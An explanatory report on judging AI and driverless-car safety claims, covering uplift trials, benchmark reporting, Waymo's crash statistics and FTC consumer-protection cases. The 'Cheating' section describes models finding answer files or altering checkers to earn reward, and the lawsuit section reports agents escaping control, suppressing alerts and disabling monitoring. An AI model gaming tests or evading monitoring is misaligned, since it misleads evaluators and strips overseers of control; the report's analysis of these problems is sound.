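To measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a person, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give only one group an AI system, and compare how many in each group succeed. A benchmark score can't establish uplift, because a model might answer every question about growing cells correctly and still be little use to a beginner who contaminates the dish.

Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices in a laboratory, using AI models from mid-2025. The comparison group could use the internet but not AI. This is a better baseline than no help at all, because a would-be attacker already has a search engine. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the comparison group.

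This difference is too small to show that AI made people worse. The percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one person's result could have made the groups nearly equal. Hong and colleagues also estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical individual task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI reducing the success rate by a quarter to AI more than doubling it.

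A larger trial would narrow this range, but it would be expensive. If 6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 12 per cent. That is more than four times as many people in total as Hong and colleagues had. A trial of ordinary size could therefore easily miss a doubling in the success rate of would-be bioweapon makers, which would be a terrible outcome.

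The result also applies only to the models and participants in the trial. Later models may give better help, and trained biologists might benefit more or less than novices. The trial therefore couldn't support a company's claim in late 2026 that its newest model gives no uplift. NIST's guidance on how to run such a trial is still a draft.

DualChem addresses the question much more cheaply because it doesn't require renting a laboratory. Scale's research lead described its purpose partly as measuring how much uplift a novice could get. But it scores the model's answers and doesn't measure what novices do with them.

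### What a published baseline has to specify

Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a statement such as "our model is less capable than Opus 4.6 at cyberattacks" is true, even though it sounds precise. The table lists what they would need to know to judge it.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The ability that the test is supposed to measure, the kinds of task and the scoring rule |
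| Comparator | The exact model and version, or the people and the help they had |
| Tools | The instructions, software and computing budget, and whether safeguards were on |
| Attempts | The number of tries per task and which of them count |
| Cheating | How evaluators look for it and how they score it |
| Error | The number of tasks and the margin of error |
| Date | When the evaluator ran the test, and on which version of it |
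| Unseen items | How much of the test was unavailable to the developer |

NIST recommends in its draft guidance on benchmarks that evaluators begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). A test for choosing an office assistant may be useless for deciding whether to restrict a model.

#### Tools and attempts

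On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 62.7 per cent with its standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes a model the task and carries out its actions. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every developer's models. The other harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model.

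Both scores are correct, but the lower one is better for comparing Astra with a rival that ran on the same harness. The higher one is closer to what Astra can do with software its developer built to help it. That matters more for a danger threshold, since skilled attackers will build such software too. Comparing Astra's 99.9 with a rival's score on the standard harness would be misleading, because some of the gap would come from the software.

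Smaller testing choices also affect scores. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai for mathematics and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. It also noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and computing budget. For the capability tests, it turned off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability.

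#### Cheating

A model can get the reward without doing the task, for example by finding the answer file or changing the program that checks its work. Suppose Larkfield's model takes a test of 100 tasks and solves 50 properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30.

| Treatment of the 20 tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% |
| Leave them out | 62.5% |
| Count them as successes | 70% |

All three scores come from the same run but treat cheating differently. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting it as success may not measure the skill the test is named for. Leaving those tasks out makes the test easier if the model cheats mainly on the hard ones.

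A single headline figure may not be enough. METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete, published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and didn't consider them robust. A company or a critic could cite whichever value suited their argument, and a reader who saw only that one wouldn't know about the others.

Evaluators also have to notice when a model cheats. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass after making a serious mistake along the way, which evaluators can catch only by reading the steps it took.

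#### Error

Suppose Larkfield's model solves 62 per cent of 50 tasks and Morrow's solves 54 per cent of another 50 from the same wide pool. Larkfield advertises a lead of eight points. If the two results are independent samples, the 95 per cent margin on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.19,

or about 19 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points in Larkfield's favour to 11 in Morrow's. It would take about 290 tasks for each model to bring the margin down to eight points.

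Giving both models the same 50 tasks can help, because an assessor can then look at the tasks on which they differ. Larkfield's model solves 31 and Morrow's solves 27. If Larkfield's solved 14 that Morrow's missed and Morrow's solved ten that Larkfield's missed, the margin of error on the difference is still about 19 points. If Larkfield's solved everything that Morrow's did plus four more, the evidence is stronger, although if the models were equally good, all four differences would still favour Larkfield's one time in 16. The models' percentage scores are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to publish the results task by task, or at least the number of tasks on which the models differed.

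Jamison reports that, according to NIST, common evaluation practices often fail to quantify this kind of uncertainty adequately. CAISI's later reports quantified it better. The GLM-5.2 report gives a margin of error for almost every score, which shows that GLM-5.2's 41.7 ± 4.5 on PortBench isn't distinguishable from DeepSeek V4's 43.8 ± 5.4.

#### Saturation and dates

Adding more tasks doesn't help if they are too easy, a problem that also affects the EU's reference-model rule. In the same report, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on SMT 2025, a school mathematics test, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80.1, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score. A company that wanted to call its model as capable as Mythos Preview, or no more dangerous, could accurately quote the mathematics scores as support. An evaluator can guard against this by dropping a benchmark once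 the leading models score near the top. Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, for example, leaves almost no room to measure improvement under the same conditions.

Replacing a benchmark makes it hard to compare new scores with old ones. NIST warned that the censorship scores in a December 2025 evaluation weren't directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because the centre had added questions. An evaluator can solve this by running the older models on the new version, but that costs money and requires the old models to still be available. Availability is easier to ensure for a model with public weights than for one that its developer can withdraw.

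## Driverless cars and the claim to be safer than human drivers

The comparison group in the uplift trial described above was about 76 people with internet access. Makers of driverless cars have a much larger one, since Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and the police record many of their crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses such records to claim that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The evidence is strong, but Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show whether the same is true of fatal crashes.

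### Self-assessments that no company could fail

In 2017 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, invited developers of driverless cars to publish Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* lists 12 subjects to cover, including how the car detects objects, where and when it can operate, what it does when something fails, how it resists hackers and what data it records. For each subject, NHTSA encouraged companies to state either that they had considered it during development or that it didn't apply.

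A company that had considered cybersecurity but handled it poorly could truthfully give the same answer as one that had handled it well. NHTSA wrote that "no single standard exists" for measuring a company's methods. It didn't approve the assessments, so none could fail, and it couldn't compel anyone to publish one. It also urged states not to turn the guidance into law. It did keep its power over vehicles with safety defects.

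The assessments at least gave the public an account of each company's approach. NHTSA links to 26 companies' documents on its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page and warns that a listing isn't federal approval. It seems to expect few new assessments. When it renewed the scheme's paperwork in 2025, it requested clearance for four responses, down from 20, according to OMB.report's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025).

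### Compulsory crash reports

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version requires a report if the system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash and, for example, someone died, someone went to hospital or an airbag inflated (PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*), so companies can no longer choose which serious crashes the public hears about.

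The reports still need careful handling. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse. It now requires companies to report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly, and it has added a minimum level of property damage for less severe crashes of automated cars. An analyst who simply counted reports might mistake a drop caused by the new minimum for an improvement in driving.

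Crash reports also don't give a crash rate, which requires the number of miles driven. Waymo must report its crashes, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### Waymo's results

Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo's cars with human crash records. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to the summary in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

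| Crashes | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| *Injury crashes by type* | | | | |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
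| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human rate as exact, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human baseline. They are wide where Waymo had few crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

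Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear figure includes cases where another driver rear-ended a Waymo. This may partly explain why the improvement is smaller for that type of crash.

### How Waymo built the human baseline

Waymo had to count human crashes the same way it counted its own. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed car per 100 miles. A taxi company's record resembles the second figure, because it counts each of its own cars that crashes. Nationally, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the crash figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

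Waymo then adjusted the human baseline for place and road type. It used police and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre. If they drive equally in both, their average is four. If Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre, the fair baseline is 5.2. Quartz (2026) said Waymo was compared with people driving identical routes, but the records aren't that detailed.

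The adjustment for unreported crashes affects the headline figure most. A federal study estimated that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. It made no such correction for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look safer than they are.

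Waymo couldn't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty trips probably explain little of the gap in injuries, because airbags still inflate in an empty Waymo and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large.

### Other baselines give other answers

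The city used for the human baseline can greatly change the result. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90 per cent fewer than the 6.71 for human drivers there. The same rate would be 66 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, which was 1.95.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are in the baseline. Waymo's includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for asking whether its taxis improve on the traffic around them. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a ride with a sober, attentive friend would want a different baseline. If such drivers had injury crashes at half the average rate, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82 to 64 per cent, and its cars would do slightly worse than those drivers in front-to-rear crashes. Nobody knows the actual rate for attentive drivers, which Waymo says it can't calculate because no one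 records how many miles people drive while paying attention.

Waymo's advantage is only slightly smaller when it is compared with people driving newer cars. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent car models.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its baseline. It found that automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as the ride-hail drivers, and that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. At that point Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles. The study's crash rates ranged from 14 to 64 per million miles across the groups, well above the national rate based on police reports, which shows how much the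 rate depends on what counts as a crash. In Waymo's own data, 41 per cent of reported collisions with other vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

### What outsiders have checked

Waymo did the research, so it chose the baseline for its own product. The main papers have passed peer review, and anyone can download the mileage, the human crash counts and a list matching Waymo's crashes to their federal report numbers. Outsiders can therefore redo the calculation with a different baseline, which they usually can't do with an AI developer's safety claims.

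Swiss Re's work draws on insurance claims rather than crash reports, but it isn't fully independent, because Waymo took part and supplied data.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a check that doesn't depend on Waymo's mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, using compulsory reports from every company that files them. If Waymo had exaggerated its mileage, all its crash rates would look too low, but the mix would stay the same. In Waymo's latest figures, intersections account for 39 per cent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 8 per cent of Waymo's. The study found that its results agree in direction with those of Kusano and colleagues. This agreement supports the pattern in Waymo's results but can't confirm the size of the overall reduction.

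### Why deaths are harder to count

Injury crashes are common enough to compare, but deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *p* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*, that chance must be only 5 per cent, so

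n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

At the human fatality rate, 275 million miles of driving would result in three deaths on average, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would be fairly unlikely to drive that far without one. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo has driven nearly that far, and recently added roughly 50 million miles in three months.

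However, the figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A company whose cars had a 20 per cent lower death rate would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they were safer. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80 per cent, about 580 million miles would probably be enough, which is roughly twice their current total.

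Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The national death rate would also be a poor baseline for Waymo, since it covers motorways and motorcyclists and counts people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes. The rate also changes over time; Kalra and Paddock note that it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

Waymo also keeps updating its software. Its total combines every version, so the average could look good even if a recent update made the cars less safe, but restarting the count with each version would leave too few miles to learn much.

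A reliability researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the better question is how much the driving adds to that earlier evidence. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful only if the simulation is accurate and the fatal crashes of driverless cars resemble those of human drivers.

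### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the safety of the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that they improve road safety overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put draft principles out for consultation in June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

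Before a vehicle can drive itself on British roads, the government must decide that it can do so safely and legally. The draft gives officials ten principles for that decision, such as obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards early, behaving predictably and adapting to the weather. Two public agencies have begun to turn these principles into a test by assessing automated vehicles with the framework that driving examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the baseline would be a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

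The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the near future, some police forces' crash data is unreliable, and collision figures arrive only after the government has had to decide. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of approval. The government will still have to report each year on how safely the vehicles perform.

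The weakest part of the department's plan is its assumption that a fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each vehicle behaves like one. In Waymo's cities, human drivers average about one serious-injury crash every five million miles, far more miles than any examiner could observe. A short test works reasonably well for people because someone who handles ordinary traffic well can usually cope with a strange situation too. But a machine might drive perfectly for hours and then fail at something no examiner thought to include.

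The draft is stricter about statistics. A company that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's 82 per cent figure wouldn't meet that requirement, because its baseline includes every kind of driver and doesn't cover British roads.

### UN and US rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules use nearly the same standard as Britain. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and must have an audited process for managing safety, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).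 It must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

The rules set no numerical threshold for "competent and careful" driving. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts relied less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring of vehicles in use (GlobalAutoRegs). Two approval authorities could therefore disagree about the same car. Manufacturers must record safety data and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News (2026)), so officials should eventually be able to check whether vehicles with convincing safety cases drive safely.

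Sources differ on when the rules apply. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives late July 2026, while the British government expected early 2027. The dates may differ because there are two separate legal instruments. Some countries, including Canada, must adopt the rules in domestic law before they are binding there.

The US supported the UN rules, but its own policy has focused on crash reporting and easier approval. In April 2025 NHTSA revised its reporting order and announced wider exemptions for driverless cars that don't meet every federal vehicle standard, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Neither measure set a crash rate that driverless cars must meet. In March 2026 NHTSA asked to keep collecting crash reports for another three years.

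### What is missing for general-purpose models

Waymo's claim can be checked because people and driverless cars do the same job, so their safety can be compared per mile. General-purpose models have no comparable unit, because harm per million requests would depend mostly on who was asking and for what. A million requests for recipes carry very different risks from a million requests for help with virology.

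AI evaluators also lack a human baseline, at least for the worst harms. Police have decades of data on ordinary drivers, but very few people have ever tried to make a biological weapon. An uplift trial can supply a comparison group, but only for laboratory tasks that stand in for making one.

Some incident reporting is compulsory, but the EU's reports go to the authorities, so the public can't combine them with figures on use. A model's role in an attack is also much harder to detect than damage to a car. If a criminal uses Larkfield's model to help with an attack and never says so, Larkfield may have nothing to report.

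Even perfect records would reveal little about the risk of rare catastrophes. SaferAI gave an example of a risk tolerance in which the chance of more than $500 million in damage stays below 1 per cent a year. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a developer relying on experience alone would need 298 years without such an event to show with 95 per cent confidence that it met this tolerance, and it would have replaced the model many times by then. Carmakers can learn something about fatal crashes from lesser ones, which are common and often have similar causes. An AI developer could try to learn from minor misuse in the same way, but a model that reliably refuses to help with petty fraud might still help someone make a pathogen.

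## The US Federal Trade Commission and unproven claims about AI products

Waymo chose to publish the evidence behind its safety claim, but any company that makes a factual claim about an AI product to American customers is supposed to have evidence for it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers most of what a company tells its customers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act on a claim even if the company made it voluntarily.

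### Deception and the reasonable-basis rule

The Commission set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money. If a claim has two reasonable interpretations and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one.

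Under a second policy statement, from 1984, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Suppose Larkfield advertises that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, but has never measured this. Customers will assume that it has, so the advertisement is deceptive even if a later test gives exactly 99 per cent. How much evidence Larkfield needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. It needs no evidence to call its model "delightful", because no test could show that to be true or false.

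When Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments, they often couldn't tell whether a company had done nothing or had acted without publishing what it did. The rule helps with this problem because the Commission can demand the company's records, and making an objective claim without evidence is itself a violation.

### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado sold a tool called AI Content Detector, which was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI model had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed more than 98 per cent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing.

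The model behind the tool seems to have been built for a different purpose. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint as alleging that the model's developers trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles, although Workado's website had listed blogs, Wikipedia and essays. Workado hadn't created, trained or fine-tuned the model. It took the model from Hugging Face, as CyberScoop reported, and never tested whether it would be as accurate on the marketing copy and other plain text that users typically submitted. The 98 per cent figure may have been right for abstracts, but a test on one kind of text is not a reasonable basis for a claim about all kinds.

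The 53 per cent figure is ambiguous. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss", which is fair if the figure covers human and AI texts in equal numbers. But Truth in Advertising describes it as the share of AI-written texts that the tool identified. Suppose the tool checked 100 AI texts and 100 human ones, caught 53 of the AI texts and never flagged a human one. It would then have classified 153 of the 200 texts correctly, or 76.5 per cent, which is mediocre but much better than a coin toss. Both percentages are far below 98, so the ambiguity matters more to someone choosing a detector than it did to the case.

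Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) requires that any claim Workado makes about how well its covered products work not be misleading, and that the company have competent and reliable evidence for the claim when it makes it. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years.

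The order sets no minimum accuracy. Workado could keep selling a detector that is right 53 per cent of the time, as long as it doesn't claim higher accuracy. The Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but each violation of a final order can cost the company up to $53,088.

### IntelliVision and the NIST rankings

IntelliVision sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. In December 2024 the FTC challenged four of the company's claims. The table combines accounts from the FTC, Mondaq and *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

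| IntelliVision's claim | The Commission's allegation |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Its algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of 19 December 2023 |
| Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates differed between demographic groups |
| Trained on millions of faces | It used images of about 100,000 people, and software made variants of them |
| A photo or video can't fool the system | It lacked adequate tests to support this |

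NIST has tested face recognition for years. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers don't have. It then publishes the error rates, with separate figures for groups such as men and women. The Commission could therefore compare IntelliVision with its competitors without running a test or choosing the competitors itself. The ranking predated the complaint by almost a year, so IntelliVision couldn't easily argue that the Commission had picked a test to suit its case. The company could also have looked up the ranking before it wrote the advertisement.

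For Workado, by contrast, the evidence was a test of one product, which was enough to check a claim of 98 per cent accuracy. Checking a claim to be among the best also requires testing competitors' products, and few customers could afford to test them all.

A ranking is limited evidence because it doesn't show how far apart the algorithms are. If the top 150 differed by a few hundredths of a percentage point, the algorithm in 120th place might be accurate enough for any practical purpose. NIST also didn't define "one of the highest". A company ranked outside the top 100 has a weak claim to the phrase, but one in 40th place could reasonably argue that it applies.

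A claim of "zero bias" is even harder to support, because "bias" has several meanings. Suppose software compares 10,000 pairs of photographs from each of two groups, with each pair showing two different people, and wrongly matches ten pairs in the first group and 40 in the second. Its accuracy is similar for both groups, at 99.9 per cent and 99.6 per cent, but people in the second group are four times as likely to be mistaken for someone else. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that IntelliVision had left customers to interpret "bias" and so needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation.

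The final order, from January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias unless competent and reliable testing supports them. The company also may not misrepresent how well its software detects a fake face or, as the law firm Hunton notes, how the software performs for different categories of people. Like the Workado order, this one doesn't require the company to improve its software.

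If Larkfield called its language model the safest on the market, the Commission would have no comparable ranking to consult. CAISSI has stopped publishing results for named models, and its reports never covered the whole market. The Commission could still ask Larkfield for its evidence. If Larkfield produced a reasonable-looking internal test, the two sides would have to argue about whether it was good enough, and experts haven't agreed on how to do such tests.

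### Could a broken safety commitment be deceptive?

Workado and IntelliVision made claims about products they were already selling. Safety commitments are often promises about what a company will do later, and many are vague. The table shows how the same law might treat four statements by Larkfield.

| Statement | Is it definite enough? |
|---|---|
| "Outside experts tested this model for two weeks before release" | Yes. It describes a past event, and records would show whether it happened |
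| "Our model refuses more dangerous requests than Morrow's" | Yes. Larkfield needs a fair comparison before it says this |
| "We will not release a model that breaks into three of ten test networks" | Probably, but breaking the promise doesn't prove that it was deceptive when Larkfield made it |
| "We are deeply committed to safety" | Probably not |

The third kind is the most important for safety frameworks. A company can make a promise sincerely and later change its mind, but if Larkfield leaves an abandoned promise on its website, customers will take it as a description of what the company does now, and that description is false. The Commission has used similar reasoning about privacy policies for decades. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the resulting order. Safety frameworks resemble privacy policies because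 both describe conduct that outsiders can't observe.

The promise must also matter to customers, and the comparison with privacy is weaker on this point. People who use an app obviously care what happens to their photographs. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with emails may never have heard of the company's safety framework, and would probably buy the same subscription if the company dropped the framework. A hospital or bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems is more likely to care whether the developer can control it. The Commission would have a better case about an assurance in sales material for such customers than about a commitment the company signed at a summit.

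Much of the harm from an AI incident also falls on people who never relied on the promise. Hugging Face, for example, was harmed in July 2026, but not because it had believed an OpenAI advertisement. In such cases the Commission could use Section 5's ban on unfair practices rather than its ban on deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Unfairness doesn't require a false statement, so a company that promised nothing could also be liable. But the Commission would have to show that the company's safeguards were unreasonable, which again raises the question of what standard to use.

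In its defence, Larkfield could argue that its promise was a goal, that customers didn't care about it, or that its evidence was reasonable at the time, before a new kind of attack exposed its limits. It could also argue that a framework addressed to governments isn't advertising, or point to the weaknesses it disclosed in a technical report, though a caveat on page 60 may not correct the impression left by a confident headline.

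OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by saying that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the narrower reading. That defense would be riskier under Section 5 than under SB 53, because the deception test gives less weight to what the company privately intended than to what a reasonable reader would understand. Section 5 also has no general equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception. But a deception claim under Section 5, unlike a claim under SB 53, requires the statement to matter to customers.

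### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It covered alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, ABC News reported in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

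Two weeks later the Commission sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, covered incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The marketing materials could matter most to a deception case because they show what the companies told customers, while the incident records show what was happening at the time. When Keith (2026) described the investigation in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the Commission had not said whether it had found a violation.

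States have similar consumer laws and have acted faster. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August about the Hugging Face incident. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection, data privacy and other laws, but didn't identify a false statement. They asked the company to protect whistleblowers and to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and of employees' concerns about testing.

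They also asked the company to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it had shown it could run them safely. That request is understandable after such an incident, but developers also use these evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. A company that stopped them for long might be unable to keep its promise to test.

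On 14 October eight states, six of which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI separately over ChatGPT. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states accuse the company of promoting the chatbot as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. Florida had already sued in June. These cases are closer to ordinary consumer law than the August letter was, because they concern a product and the people who used it. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different ages.

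California's lawsuit of 16 November comes closest to testing a safety assurance about a company's internal work. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. "Constant oversight" is a fairly definite description of current practice, though the meaning of "strict" is open to argument.

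The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). How alarming that number is depends on what counts as losing control and how many tests OpenAI ran. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That report would be stronger evidence of deception if OpenAI knew of the weakness when it gave its assurances.

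Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs may have identified the same challenge, but that wouldn't excuse misleading statements about it.

### Is case-by-case enforcement enough?

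The FTC has reversed at least one earlier AI order. In 2024 it barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service because the company's AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews that bore little relation to what the user had typed in. Ferguson dissented, arguing that a tool isn't illegal merely because someone might use it to deceive. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and in December the Commission set the Rytr order aside.

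The Rytr decision seems to leave the reasonable-basis rule intact. The case against Rytr was about lies its customers might tell, whereas the cases against Workado and IntelliVision were about the companies' own advertising. The Commission also finalised the Workado order a month after the Action Plan appeared. A frontier developer could still read the Rytr decision as a sign that the Commission won't hold it responsible for every misuse of its model.

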